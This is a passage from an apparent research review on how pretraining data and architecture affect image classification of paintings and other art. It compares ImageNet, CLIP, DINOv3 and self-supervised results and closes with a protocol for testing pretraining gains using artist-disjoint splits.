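| CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 50.2 | 51.3 | – |
| Cars | 39.6 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| Aircraft | 36.1 | 36.9 | – |
| Birds | 38.4 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| Food | 56.2 | 56.9 | 39.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 67.4 |
| Flowers | 82.9 | 82.9 | – |

Removing harmful classes raised accuracy on ten of the eleven targets, by 1.3 points on average across all eleven. Each figure is the best result over different numbers of removed classes, so the smallest gains are doubtful. The results don't show that pretraining does worse than training from scratch, because the comparison includes no networks trained from scratch on the targets. The features were also frozen, and fine-tuning could repair some of the damage from the harmful classes.

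Choosing pretraining classes by subject lowered accuracy on seven of the eight targets, by 4 to 18 points, partly because it left far fewer images for pretraining. A museum that pretrained its classifier only on the ImageNet classes that appear in its paintings would probably lose accuracy too.

Some ImageNet classes harm predictions by leading the model to confuse similar categories. Models often classified one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog as a horse, and removing ImageNet's "sorrel horse" class from pretraining made the correct answer more common. However, removing a harmful class does not reliably help. Among 26 pairs of a class and an image whose prediction it strongly harmed, removing the class improved the prediction in 16 cases and worsened it in nine.

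A pretraining class can also influence predictions through appearance alone. The "starfish" class helped with pictures of similarly shaped things, and "rapeseed" helped with yellow-green ones. Classes unrelated to art could help with style labels in the same way, but the existing results aren't enough to identify them. Jain and colleagues saw a smaller benefit when they chose classes for other targets using the CIFAR-10 influences than when they used influences estimated for each target.

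### Pretraining on the target images alone

If ImageNet helps mainly by supplying more images, a network pretrained on the target collection alone should do much worse. El-Nouby and colleagues tested this on DomainNet's clip art (34,019 training images), paintings (52,867) and sketches (49,115). They pretrained transformers on these images without labels, then fine-tuned them on the same images with labels.

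They used two self-supervised methods. BEiT hides some patches of an image and trains the network to predict which pattern from a fixed visual vocabulary belongs in each. Their own variant, SplitMask, divides the patches into two sets and trains the network to predict each set from the other and to give both sets similar overall descriptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a small transformer (ViT-S) and then a larger one (ViT-B).

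| Pretraining | Clip art | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 / 41.9 | 38.4 / 37.6 | 37.2 / 34.9 |
| ImageNet with labels | 79.6 / 80.0 | 74.2 / 73.8 | 72.5 / 72.6 |
| ImageNet without labels, BEiT | 75.3 / 78.0 | 68.7 / 71.5 | 68.5 / 71.4 |
| Target images only, BEiT | – | 69.0 / 70.7 | – |
| Target images only, SplitMask | 78.3 / 79.3 | 69.2 / 72.0 | 70.7 / 72.1 |

Pretraining on labelled ImageNet gave the best result in every column. On paintings, it beat SplitMask by 5.0 points with the small transformer and 1.8 with the larger one. But when BEiT was pretrained without labels on each dataset, ImageNet had no consistent advantage over the paintings, despite having 24 times as many images. Much of ImageNet's benefit here therefore seems to come from its labels, although the labelled and unlabelled rows also differ in training method. ImageNet's and DomainNet's labels both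 name objects, so ImageNet's labels might help less with classifying style.

The gap of about 36 points between labelled ImageNet and no pretraining is a poor measure of what the photographs contribute. El-Nouby and colleagues also list a ResNet-50 that another team trained on the same paintings without ImageNet, and it reached 53.5%. A transformer can also gain a lot from pretraining without additional images. On Stanford Cars, the small transformer scored 35.3% from scratch and 92.8% after SplitMask pretraining on the same 8,144 photographs, slightly above its 92.2% with labelled ImageNet.

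This approach takes a lot of computation. Pretraining on the paintings lasted 5,000 epochs, or about 264 million image views, compared with 384 million for ImageNet. The smaller collections also needed stronger augmentation and heavier masking to prevent overfitting, and BEiT training became unstable on the clip art and sketches.

More recent results from other fields favour images of the target's own kind more strongly:

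- *LeJEPA* (2025) reports that pretraining on a set of galaxy images gave better galaxy classification than DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, both with frozen features and after fine-tuning.
- *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar advantage over models pretrained on natural images, using two million fetal ultrasound images.
- In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026), switching from generic to domain-specific pretraining improved plant classification more than using a larger transformer did.

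A collection too small for this can still be used to adapt an existing model. *DIET-CP* (2025) reports gains from continuing self-supervised pretraining on a small target set when the target images differed from those the original model was trained on. The extra RASTA stage similarly adapted a model to paintings, but it used style labels.

### Removing art from web images

CLIP models recognise paintings and sketches far better than ImageNet networks do, and CLIP's training data contain many such pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether those pictures are the reason. They trained classifiers on 13,000 hand-labelled web images to separate photographs from renditions, then set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set were correctly classified. These thresholds excluded most of the 200 million web images, leaving about 57 million photographs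 and 16 million renditions. The researchers filtered the test sets in the same way.

Next they trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each category, so the test requires no labelled paintings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the filtered test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
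|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training images included none, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. More photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition tests, the photograph-only models reached only about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally many random web images, at training sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the objects shown in the two collections, so the renditions may have included more of the tested objects.

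Models trained on more photographs still needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A mixture of photographs and renditions gave the best overall results, but the best proportion is uncertain. The paper's text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per photograph.

The renditions average combines paintings with clip art, infographics, sketches and doodles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues report results for each separately in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs and DomainNet's photographs, added selected DomainNet images, and tested the models on 15 kinds of object. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

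| Training images | Painting | Clip art | Sketch | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 34.1 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Plus the four other non-photographic domains | 33.8 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Plus the test domain, without the 15 objects | 31.4 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| Plus the test domain, with the 15 objects | 45.5 | 37.2 | 50.3 | 56.0 |

Models trained only on photographs did much better on paintings than on drawings of any kind. Training on the test domain also helped less for paintings (11 points) than for sketches (31 points). Kempf and colleagues observe that paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, which may be why training on clip art helped with sketches, and vice versa, but neither helped with paintings.

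Paintings of other objects did not help either. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learns a shortcut, which is to classify every painting as one of the objects that appeared as paintings in its training data. They tested this idea on sketches, and accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the added sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers in the test.

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, and its few renditions seem to contribute little to what a network learns about paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained some ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet images that their classifier accepted as natural, and others on random ImageNet subsets of the same size. They found no significant difference between the two groups on any test set, including the renditions.

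These results suggest that a museum without labelled paintings would do better with a backbone whose pretraining data included art. However, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that how well a model learned to match such images with their labels matters more than whether its pretraining data included similar ones. If the museum has labelled paintings, fine-tuning on them can supply much of what the photographs lack. El-Nouby and colleagues' networks, pretrained on labelled photographs, reached 74% on DomainNet's paintings after fine-tuning.

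### Cost, and the missing test on style

Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Jain and colleagues trained 7,540 networks, each taking about half an hour on a single graphics processor, for a total of about 3,800 hours. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 hours on faster processors to train about 28 CLIP models, and Kempf and colleagues used about 25,000 hours in total.

The compute required limits how many architectures anyone can try. Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet. Jain and colleagues estimated influences with ResNet-18, although the resulting choice of classes also worked fairly well for ResNet-50. Kempf and colleagues repeated their clip art and sketch experiments with two transformers and found similar trends, but did not repeat the painting experiment.

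None of these experiments used style or artist classification as the target task. Anyone who still had the 7,540 networks could estimate the influence of every ImageNet class on WikiArt styles by training only a new final layer for each network. An experiment needing less computation would remove a large group of classes, such as all the animals, and compare the result with removing the same number of classes at random. If style accuracy fell no further without the animals than without the random classes, animal photographs would have no special value for recognising style.

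## Comparisons of published pretrained models on art

In tests on art, models pretrained on more images than ImageNet-1K contains, or on images with captions, have mostly done better than models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, sometimes by more than 15 points. The reason is hard to establish because a newer model usually differs from an older one in pretraining data, architecture, size and training objective all at once.

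### Recognising objects in paintings

In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned published models on photographs alone and tested them on other kinds of images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-22K is the full ImageNet dataset, with about 14 million images. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network. DeiT, Swin and ViT are transformers, and ALBEF is a ViT trained mainly on captioned images. The bird paintings show 200 species.

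| Model | Pretraining data | DomainNet painting | Bird paintings | Office-Home art | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 45.2 | 42.3 | 66.1 | 6.5 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet-1K | 49.2 | 58.0 | 70.0 | 6.9 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-1K | 52.6 | 57.1 | 75.7 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1K | 55.5 | 45.4 | 73.7 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-22K | 57.8 | 69.9 | 78.4 | 8.1 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-22K | 60.0 | 70.3 | 82.6 | 10.2 |
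| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22K | 59.9 | 65.2 | 81.5 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | ImageNet-22K | 62.2 | 71.9 | 85.1 | 11.4 |
| ALBEF (ViT-B) | Images with captions | 65.3 | – | 81.7 | 12.8 |

Accuracy on DomainNet's paintings rose by 17.0 points from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-XL, and the models in between allow a rough breakdown. Switching to ConvNeXt-B with the same pretraining data added 10.3 points, pretraining on ImageNet-22K added another 4.4, and using a network four times as large added 2.3. More than half of the improvement therefore required no new pretraining images. Size explains part of the 10.3-point gain, because ConvNeXt-B has nearly four times as many weights as ResNet-50. A ConvNeXt of about ResNet-50's size reached 50.8%.

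On bird paintings, the same three steps added 3.1, 19.8 and 6.7 points, so the pretraining data mattered most. ImageNet-22K adds both images and categories, and the added categories may explain the gain. Kim and colleagues also tested a model trained on JFT-300M, a far larger collection of photographs, with machine-assigned labels from only 1,000 categories. It improved less on the bird paintings, and they suggest this was because it had so few categories.

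The benefit of the extra data in ImageNet-22K also depends on the architecture. Pretraining on it raised Swin-B's accuracy by 7.4 points on DomainNet's paintings and 13.2 on the birds, compared with 4.4 and 19.8 for ConvNeXt-B.

From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-XL, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.9 on Quickdraw, 2.0 on DomainNet's paintings and 3.5 on bird paintings. The Quickdraw gain is small in percentage points because accuracy started very low. Stronger pretraining helped with quick drawings but still left nearly nine in ten misclassified.

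ALBEF's result is the best evidence in the table that pretraining on captions helps. ALBEF scored 7.5 points higher on DomainNet's paintings than the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has the same kind of image encoder. But Kim and colleagues report that ALBEF did much worse on bird paintings, perhaps because captions seldom name the species. ALBEF also had an advantage unrelated to its images, since its final layer started from text descriptions of the categories, while the other models' started from random weights.

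A strong backbone can matter more than the choice of source images. ConvNeXt-XL fine-tuned only on clip art reached 58.3% on DomainNet's paintings, while ResNet-50 reached 45.2% after fine-tuning on photographs and 30.8% after fine-tuning on clip art.

### Other reasons for differences in scores

Kim and colleagues say that a fair comparison of every combination of pretraining method, architecture and dataset is impossible, because research groups have released weights for only some of them. For example, weights for SwAV, a self-supervised method, are available for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K but not for the newer architectures.

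Comparing only ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-1K allows a narrower test, in which only the training objective changes. On Office-Home, supervised weights averaged 64.1%, and three kinds of self-supervised weights averaged 53.7% to 56.6%. On DomainNet, supervised weights averaged 30.2%, and the self-supervised weights averaged 23.1% to 30.7%. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that ImageNet's labels help more with Office-Home than with DomainNet.

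Fine-tuning settings can affect accuracy as much as a new backbone. In Kim and colleagues' own runs, ResNet-50 reached 66.1% on Office-Home's art. They also list a baseline from an earlier paper that reached 53.9% with the same backbone, pretraining data and source images. Anyone who compares a new model with an old published score may therefore mistake better fine-tuning for better pretraining.

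For the bird paintings, Kim and colleagues chose the optimiser and learning rate that worked best on the paintings themselves, because accuracy on held-out photographs poorly predicted accuracy on paintings for ResNet-50 and other small ImageNet-1K models. This unusual choice favours the small models, so their true disadvantage on bird paintings is probably larger than the table shows.

### When adaptation lowers accuracy

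Newer backbones have overtaken domain adaptation, which also trains on unlabelled target images and once looked like the main way to improve on a plain ImageNet network. The best adapted ResNet-101 in Kim and colleagues' comparison reached 56.6% accuracy on DomainNet's paintings with five labelled source domains, while ConvNeXt-XL reached 62.2% trained on photographs alone, without adaptation.

They then applied five adaptation methods to two strong backbones pretrained on ImageNet-22K. The table gives accuracy for Swin-L and then ConvNeXt-XL, with photographs as the only labelled source. CDAN, like DANN, trains the features against a classifier that predicts each image's domain.

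| Adaptation method | DomainNet painting | Bird paintings | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 / 62.2 | 73.0 / 71.9 | 11.2 / 11.4 |
| DANN (2016) | 66.6 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 80.4 | 13.0 / 8.6 |
| CDAN (2018) | 67.5 / 67.3 | 84.3 / 83.7 | 10.8 / 13.9 |
| AFN (2019) | 64.7 / 65.0 | 79.9 / 77.7 | 6.9 / 7.8 |
| MDD (2019) | 60.7 / 62.8 | 83.6 / 78.8 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| MCC (2020) | 66.3 / 66.8 | 66.7 / 78.8 | 3.0 / 1.9 |

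Adaptation raised accuracy on paintings in 18 of 20 cases. Both losses occurred with Swin-L. MDD lowered its accuracy on DomainNet's paintings by 1.8 points, and MCC lowered its accuracy on bird paintings by 6.3 points. The same methods helped ConvNeXt-XL on the same images, so neither loss can be explained by the method or the paintings alone.

On Quickdraw, adaptation lowered accuracy in seven of ten cases. The backbones recognised only about 11% of the drawings before adaptation, so adaptation may have matched the wrong objects across domains, as it may have done with Tang and Jia's networks that had no pretraining.

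Kim and colleagues make a stronger claim about Office-Home, that every adaptation method badly lowered accuracy on clip art. This seems to be a mistake caused by two swapped columns. Their table of adaptation results lists Swin-L without adaptation at 74.3% on art and 83.4% on clip art, but these figures are reversed everywhere else in the paper, as are those for ConvNeXt-XL. If Swin-L started at 74.3% on clip art, all five methods improved it, to between 77.6% and 81.9%. They also improved ConvNeXt-XL on clip art, and both backbones gained on art.

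The ranking of the five methods changed, which is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on older benchmarks. MCC was the best with ResNet backbones, but CDAN, which is two years older, had the highest average with these two backbones.

### Alignment between images and labels

Average accuracy on paintings doesn't show the large differences between individual pictures. Teterwak and colleagues tried to predict which pictures a fine-tuned model would classify correctly. They used an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images.

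CLIP has two encoders, *f* for images and *g* for text, which produce lists of numbers of the same length. For an image *I* with the correct label *c*, let *t* be the sentence "A photo of a *c*". The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two outputs:

*a*(*I*, *t*) = *f*(*I*) · *g*(*t*) / (‖*f*(*I*)‖ ‖*g*(*t*)‖)

A higher score means the model matches the picture more closely with its correct label. Teterwak and colleagues calculated the score before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned on the source domains and measured accuracy on the target domain. Accuracy was close to zero for the lowest scores and nearly perfect for the highest.

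The alternative measure, the similarity between a test image and the most similar image in LAION-400M, predicted accuracy only weakly. When DomainNet's images were divided by similarity, accuracy was 61.4% for the more similar group and 55.3% for the rest. When the images were divided by alignment, one of the best methods reached 78.2% on the well-aligned group and 33.1% on the poorly aligned one.

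They suggest that similar images in the pretraining data help little if the model learned them badly, for example because a caption was unrelated to the object. Their searches did find exact copies of some test images in LAION-400M.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to similarity because only the alignment score uses the correct label. CLIP classifies a picture without fine-tuning by choosing the label with the highest cosine, so the alignment score partly measures whether the model could already classify the picture. For example, CLIP correctly labels a painted horse that scores 0.27 with "horse" and 0.22 with "cow", but it labels a looser sketch of a horse that scores 0.18 and 0.20 as a cow. It is not very surprising that the first picture is also easier to classify after fine-tuning.

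For the same reason, the result doesn't conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that removing renditions from web data sharply lowered accuracy on renditions. Pretraining on art may be how a model learns to align paintings with their labels, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about where that alignment comes from.

### What happens to poorly aligned paintings

To compare methods, Teterwak and colleagues called images with a score above 0.21 well aligned. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and the few above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. The table gives accuracy in per cent on paintings after training on each dataset's other domains. CLIPood and MIRO + MPA limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state.

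| Treatment of OpenCLIP | DomainNet painting, well aligned | DomainNet painting, poorly aligned | DomainNet painting, all | PACS art, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.5 | 28.7 | 68.7 | 97.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0 | 23.4 | 55.7 | 83.0 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 70.5 | 25.2 | 57.1 | 80.5 |
| MIRO + MPA | 85.5 | 36.0 | 70.4 | 97.8 |
| CLIPood | 87.6 | 39.5 | 72.6 | 98.2 |

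Every method did badly on the poorly aligned paintings. CLIPood scored 10.8 points higher on them than the unchanged model, but still misclassified about three in five.

Some of these failures have nothing to do with pretraining. About 11% of a sample of DomainNet images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20 had wrong labels, and all images in that range stayed in the test. Many of the images are also hard to classify. Even a model trained on labelled images from every domain, including the target, averaged 48.8% on DomainNet's poorly aligned images, compared with 81.6% on the well-aligned ones. DINOv2, which learned without captions, also did worse on the images that OpenCLIP aligned poorly (85.0% compared with 97.1% on PACS).

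Alignment tended to be lower when the object was small. The poorly aligned dog paintings in PACS were often hunting scenes, and the poorly aligned bridge paintings in DomainNet were often views of Venice. Many historical paintings are similarly crowded, so a benchmark in which one large object fills the frame may overstate how well a model would do on a museum's collection.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 13.0 points on DomainNet's paintings and 14.8 on PACS's. This is negative transfer in the broad sense, caused by the source images rather than the pretraining. Kumar and colleagues' remedy, a linear probe followed by fine-tuning, recovered only 1.4 points on DomainNet and worsened the result on PACS. Their large gains evidently don't carry over to every backbone and training schedule.

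The fine-tuning method can even cancel the advantage of a better-pretrained backbone. OpenCLIP reached 55.7% accuracy on DomainNet's paintings after ordinary fine-tuning on five source domains, about the same as ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-1K weights and photographs as its only source domain. The two studies used different settings, so the match is partly a coincidence, but a museum that fine-tuned OpenCLIP this way could lose most of its benefit.

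ImageNet-R scores are just as sensitive to how a pretrained model is adapted. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the same CLIP weights scored 18 points higher with a linear probe than after fine-tuning. Ranking published models by ImageNet-R score therefore partly ranks their training procedures. ImageNet-R's labels also name objects, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a backbone suits style or artist classification.

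Teterwak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. It averaged 7.6% on DomainNet, compared with 58.9% for a CLIP model trained with the same method. They take this as evidence that current methods depend on strong pretraining, but the gap is much larger than the gain from pretraining. The two models have different architectures, and the 7.6% must be largely due to unsuitable training settings. Yu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on DomainNet, using fewer source domains, and their six scores average 33.3%.

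### Style and artist labels

Two studies from 2026 compared published backbones on the labels art historians use. Efthymiou, Rudinac and colleagues (2026), in *VL-KGE*, trained linear probes on frozen features from CLIP, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet, and BLIP, which learned partly by generating captions. Their smaller WikiArt collection has 76,000 works by 750 artists, and the larger has 217,000 by about 4,200. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for tags, where it gives mean average precision.

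| Collection and task | ImageNet ViT | BLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller: style | 56.0 | 61.1 | 73.7 |
| Smaller: artist | 44.5 | 41.2 | 70.1 |
| Smaller: period | 59.9 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| Smaller: tags | 57.6 | 61.1 | 69.0 |
| Larger: style | 51.4 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| Larger: artist | 39.5 | 43.0 | 64.7 |
| Larger: year, within ten years | 10.4 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| Larger: tags | 17.4 | 28.0 | 36.4 |

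CLIP was best on every task and had its largest lead in naming artists, about 25 points over the ImageNet model. BLIP did worse than the ImageNet model at naming artists in the smaller collection, so training with captions does not guarantee better features for art. Efthymiou and colleagues attribute CLIP's lead over BLIP to its objective of matching images with captions instead of generating captions. The two models also learned from different images, which could explain the difference equally well.

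CLIP may have an advantage on WikiArt because many of the paintings are widely reproduced online, often with a caption that names the painter. If CLIP's training data included such pages, its features may separate painters partly because it learned from the same pictures. That would help a museum sort famous works, but the scores could overstate how well CLIP would do on an unpublished collection.

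Another of Efthymiou and colleagues' experiments suggests that the ImageNet model's weakness is specific to art. They trained models to complete a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which artist made which painting. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's list, so a perfect score is 1. With one standard method, the ImageNet ViT scored 0.923 on a graph illustrated with ImageNet photographs, ahead of BLIP (0.909) and just behind CLIP (0.935). On the smaller WikiArt graph, it scored 0.649, well behind BLIP (0.705) and CLIP (0.781). The text encoders differed too, so the images may not account for the whole change.

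In *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification*, Melis, Bilardello and colleagues (2026) compared frozen CLIP and DINOv3 features with an EfficientNetV2-L that they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. They used about 80,000 WikiArt paintings and held out a tenth for testing. DINOv3, released in 2025, learned from images without captions. The nearest-neighbour method gives each painting the label of the most similar training painting, and the text-prompt method compares each painting with sentences such as "A painting in the Cubism style".

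| Backbone and method | Style accuracy (%) | Genre accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L, fine-tuned | 68.6 | 82.2 |
| DINOv3, text prompts | 27.4 | 67.2 |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbour | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 65.0 | 83.6 |
| CLIP, text prompts | 41.9 | 64.4 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbour | 70.6 | 81.7 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 69.2 | 84.9 |

With a linear probe, CLIP beat the fine-tuned ImageNet network by 2.7 points on genre but by only 0.6 on style. With about 8,000 test paintings, the sampling error on each style score is roughly 0.5 points, so CLIP's lead on style could easily be due to chance. In the table published by Melis and colleagues, DINOv3's linear probe scored 3.6 points below the ImageNet network on style, and CLIP's scored below the nearest-neighbour method. These results contradict their statement that linear probes outperformed all other methods.

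CLIP's advantage here is much smaller than Efthymiou and colleagues found, and the main reason is probably that Melis and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet network. In Gonthier and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised style accuracy from 31% to 55%, and that 24-point gain is larger than CLIP's lead over a frozen ImageNet model. Melis and colleagues tested neither a frozen ImageNet network nor a fine-tuned CLIP, so their results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. A museum can get about the same accuracy from CLIP by training one layer as from an ImageNet network by training all of it.

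Fine-tuning CLIP might not help much. When Efthymiou and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder for the smaller WikiArt graph, the validation score fell from 0.784 to 0.753, though they used the same training settings throughout rather than tuning them for this case.

CLIP's strong nearest-neighbour result may partly come from recognising artists, since a painting's closest match may well be another work from the same series. Melis and colleagues do not mention splitting the data so that no artist appears in both the training and test sets. The next section covers a comparison of four encoders that used such a split.

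### Style in CLIP's features and in its words

CLIP's weak results with text prompts might mean it has learned little about style. Ghildyal, Wang and Liu (2025) tested this in *WP-CLIP* with five contrasts that the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin used to describe style, such as clear outlines (linear) versus blended colour and light (painterly). They used CLIP to compare each image with the two opposing words, then ranked the images by the result. For all five contrasts, the correlation between CLIP's ranking and human ratings was practically zero (between −0.06 and 0.06).

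Fine-tuning CLIP on 1,000 rated paintings raised the correlations to between 0.30 and 0.57 on 800 computer-generated artworks. CLIP's image features probably already contained relevant information, since such a small training set would otherwise not have been enough. The original failure may have come mostly from how CLIP matches pictures to words, since few captions describe a painting as "recessional". Melis and colleagues' results also suggest this, because CLIP classified 41.9% of styles correctly from text prompts and 69.2% with a linear probe on the same image features.

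### Changing the architecture but not the data

Most newer models are transformers, so some of their success on art could be due to the architecture. In *How Well Do Vision Transformers (VTs) Transfer To The Non-Natural Image Domain?*, Tonkes and Sabatelli (2022) compared four transformers with four convolutional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. They used 6,530 to 9,607 Rijksmuseum images per task, kept only the 30 most common labels, and ran every experiment five times. The table gives the mean test accuracy, in per cent, of the four networks in each group.

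| Networks | Type of object | Material | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, frozen | 86.5 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| Convolutional, frozen | 85.5 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Transformers, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 87.6 | 92.9 |
| Convolutional, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 87.7 | 93.5 |

Frozen transformers had an advantage of 1.0 to 2.3 points over convolutional networks, which disappeared with fine-tuning. The paper's text makes the advantage on artists look larger because it compares the transformers' plain accuracy with the convolutional networks' balanced accuracy (81.2%), which gives every artist equal weight.

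Differences within each group were much larger. Among the transformers, Swin's frozen features reached 90.4% on artist classification and BEiT's reached 79.7%. The score of a single ImageNet ViT, such as the one Efthymiou and colleagues used, therefore may not show how well ImageNet pretraining can work. The best convolutional network, ConvNeXt, came within two points of Swin on every task, frozen or fine-tuned.

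Accuracy also depends on the number of labels. ResNet-50's frozen features identified the artist correctly for 87.7% of works in this study, which had 30 artists, but for fewer than 10% in the 2018 experiments, which had 1,196 artists from the same museum. Tonkes and Sabatelli also repeated the object-type task with as few as a tenth of the images, and Swin and ConvNeXt still performed best.

Zhao, Jiang and Qiu (2022) had earlier varied the pretraining more directly. They fine-tuned convolutional networks from five sets of starting weights on several art classification tasks and found that those pretrained on larger datasets generalised better. They report large improvements over earlier work, but they also used higher-resolution images and Mixup, so pretraining was not the only change.

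## How to test whether pretraining helps on a given image collection

Published gains from pretraining range from below zero to more than 20 points, depending on the images, labels, network and training. Anyone with a new collection of paintings therefore has to measure the gain on it. The measurement requires a well-trained network that started from random weights, for comparison, and test paintings by artists who are not in the training set.

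### The training runs

1. Choose an architecture that has public ImageNet weights and can also learn from scratch on the available images. ResNet-50 is a reasonable choice. A transformer would probably do so badly from scratch on a few thousand paintings that almost any pretraining would look valuable.
2. Assign each artist to the training, validation or test set, and remove duplicate images.
3. Train the architecture from scratch, as a linear probe on frozen ImageNet features, and by fine-tuning the ImageNet weights.
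4. Train a linear probe on a backbone pretrained on web images, such as CLIP or DINOv3.
5. Tune each method on the validation set, with the same number of trials for each.
6. Repeat each method with at least five random seeds, which change the random starting weights and the order of the images.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with smaller training sets.
8. Run the networks on the test set only after fixing all the settings.

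The difference between the fine-tuned and scratch runs is the gain from pretraining. The two probes show whether a museum can get good results without retraining a backbone. If the web-trained backbone scores highest, it may be the best model to use, but its lead may not come from the web images.

Equal tuning effort can involve different settings, because networks trained from scratch usually need larger steps and much longer training than fine-tuned ones. For each backbone, Kim and colleagues tried three step sizes with each of two optimisers, and made the steps for the new final layer ten times as large as those for the pretrained layers. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, ran 50 trials for each pair of pretrained model and medical dataset. They drew the step size from between 0.00001 and 0.01, and also varied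 weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. All their networks started from pretrained weights, so a network trained from scratch may need a wider range. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, the search should extend past that edge.

One can check whether the scratch network has finished learning by doubling its training time. If validation accuracy rises by more than the usual difference between seeds, it is worth doubling the time again. Both the scratch and the fine-tuned network should use the same augmentation.

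The score also needs to be chosen before any tuning. If a few styles dominate the collection, plain accuracy mostly reflects those styles, while balanced accuracy gives each style equal weight. On a small set of breast scans, Claßen and colleagues found that one pretrained model came second or eleventh depending on whether they tuned and ranked the models by accuracy or by AUC.

### Accuracy against the number of labelled images

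Testing with one training set measures the gain from pretraining at only one training-set size. A plot of accuracy against the number of labelled paintings, with one line per method, also shows whether the gain shrinks as more paintings are added. Claßen and colleagues drew subsets of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of each training set, keeping class proportions constant and including each smaller subset in the larger ones. They repeated the draw with five seeds. The same design works for paintings, provided the test set stays the same.

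One can shrink a set of paintings by dropping whole artists or by keeping every artist and dropping some of their works. The resulting curves may differ, because ten more Monets probably improve a network's recognition of Impressionism less than ten works by painters missing from its training set. Dropping whole artists is the better choice for a museum that expects to acquire works by new artists.

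On a plot of accuracy against the number of labelled training images, the horizontal distance between the lines for fine-tuning and training from scratch is often easier to use than the vertical distance. If fine-tuning on 2,000 paintings gives the same accuracy as training from scratch on 8,000, a museum needs to label 6,000 fewer paintings with pretraining.

Training the scratch and fine-tuned networks with four training set sizes and five seeds takes 40 final runs in total. Twenty tuning trials per method and size add 160 more. The probes take little compute by comparison.

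### Holding out artists

Most art studies let the same painter appear in both the training and test sets. *Style or Signature?* (Ashton, 2026) measured how much this raises style accuracy with frozen features. The dataset has 320 WikiArt paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. Ashton passed each painting through CLIP and predicted its movement as the most common one among the five paintings with the most similar features.

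In the ordinary test, those neighbours could include other works by the same artist. In the artist-disjoint test, Ashton took each of the 32 artists in turn and removed all ten of that artist's works from the pool before classifying them. The table gives the share of paintings classified correctly.

| Movement | Ordinary test | Artist held out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 0.975 | 0.850 | 0.125 |
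| Cubism | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Impressionism | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.038 |
| Surrealism | 0.713 | 0.513 | 0.200 |
| All | 0.869 | 0.766 | 0.103 |

Surrealism lost five times as much accuracy as Impressionism, and Miró and Masson account for much of its low score. With each painter's own works removed, CLIP's features placed only 10% of Miró's paintings and 20% of Masson's in the right movement, compared with 50% to 80% for each of the other six Surrealists. Without Miró and Masson, the Surrealist average would be about 63%. One painter can change a movement's score by as much as 12.5 percentage points, so eight artists are too few for a precise figure.

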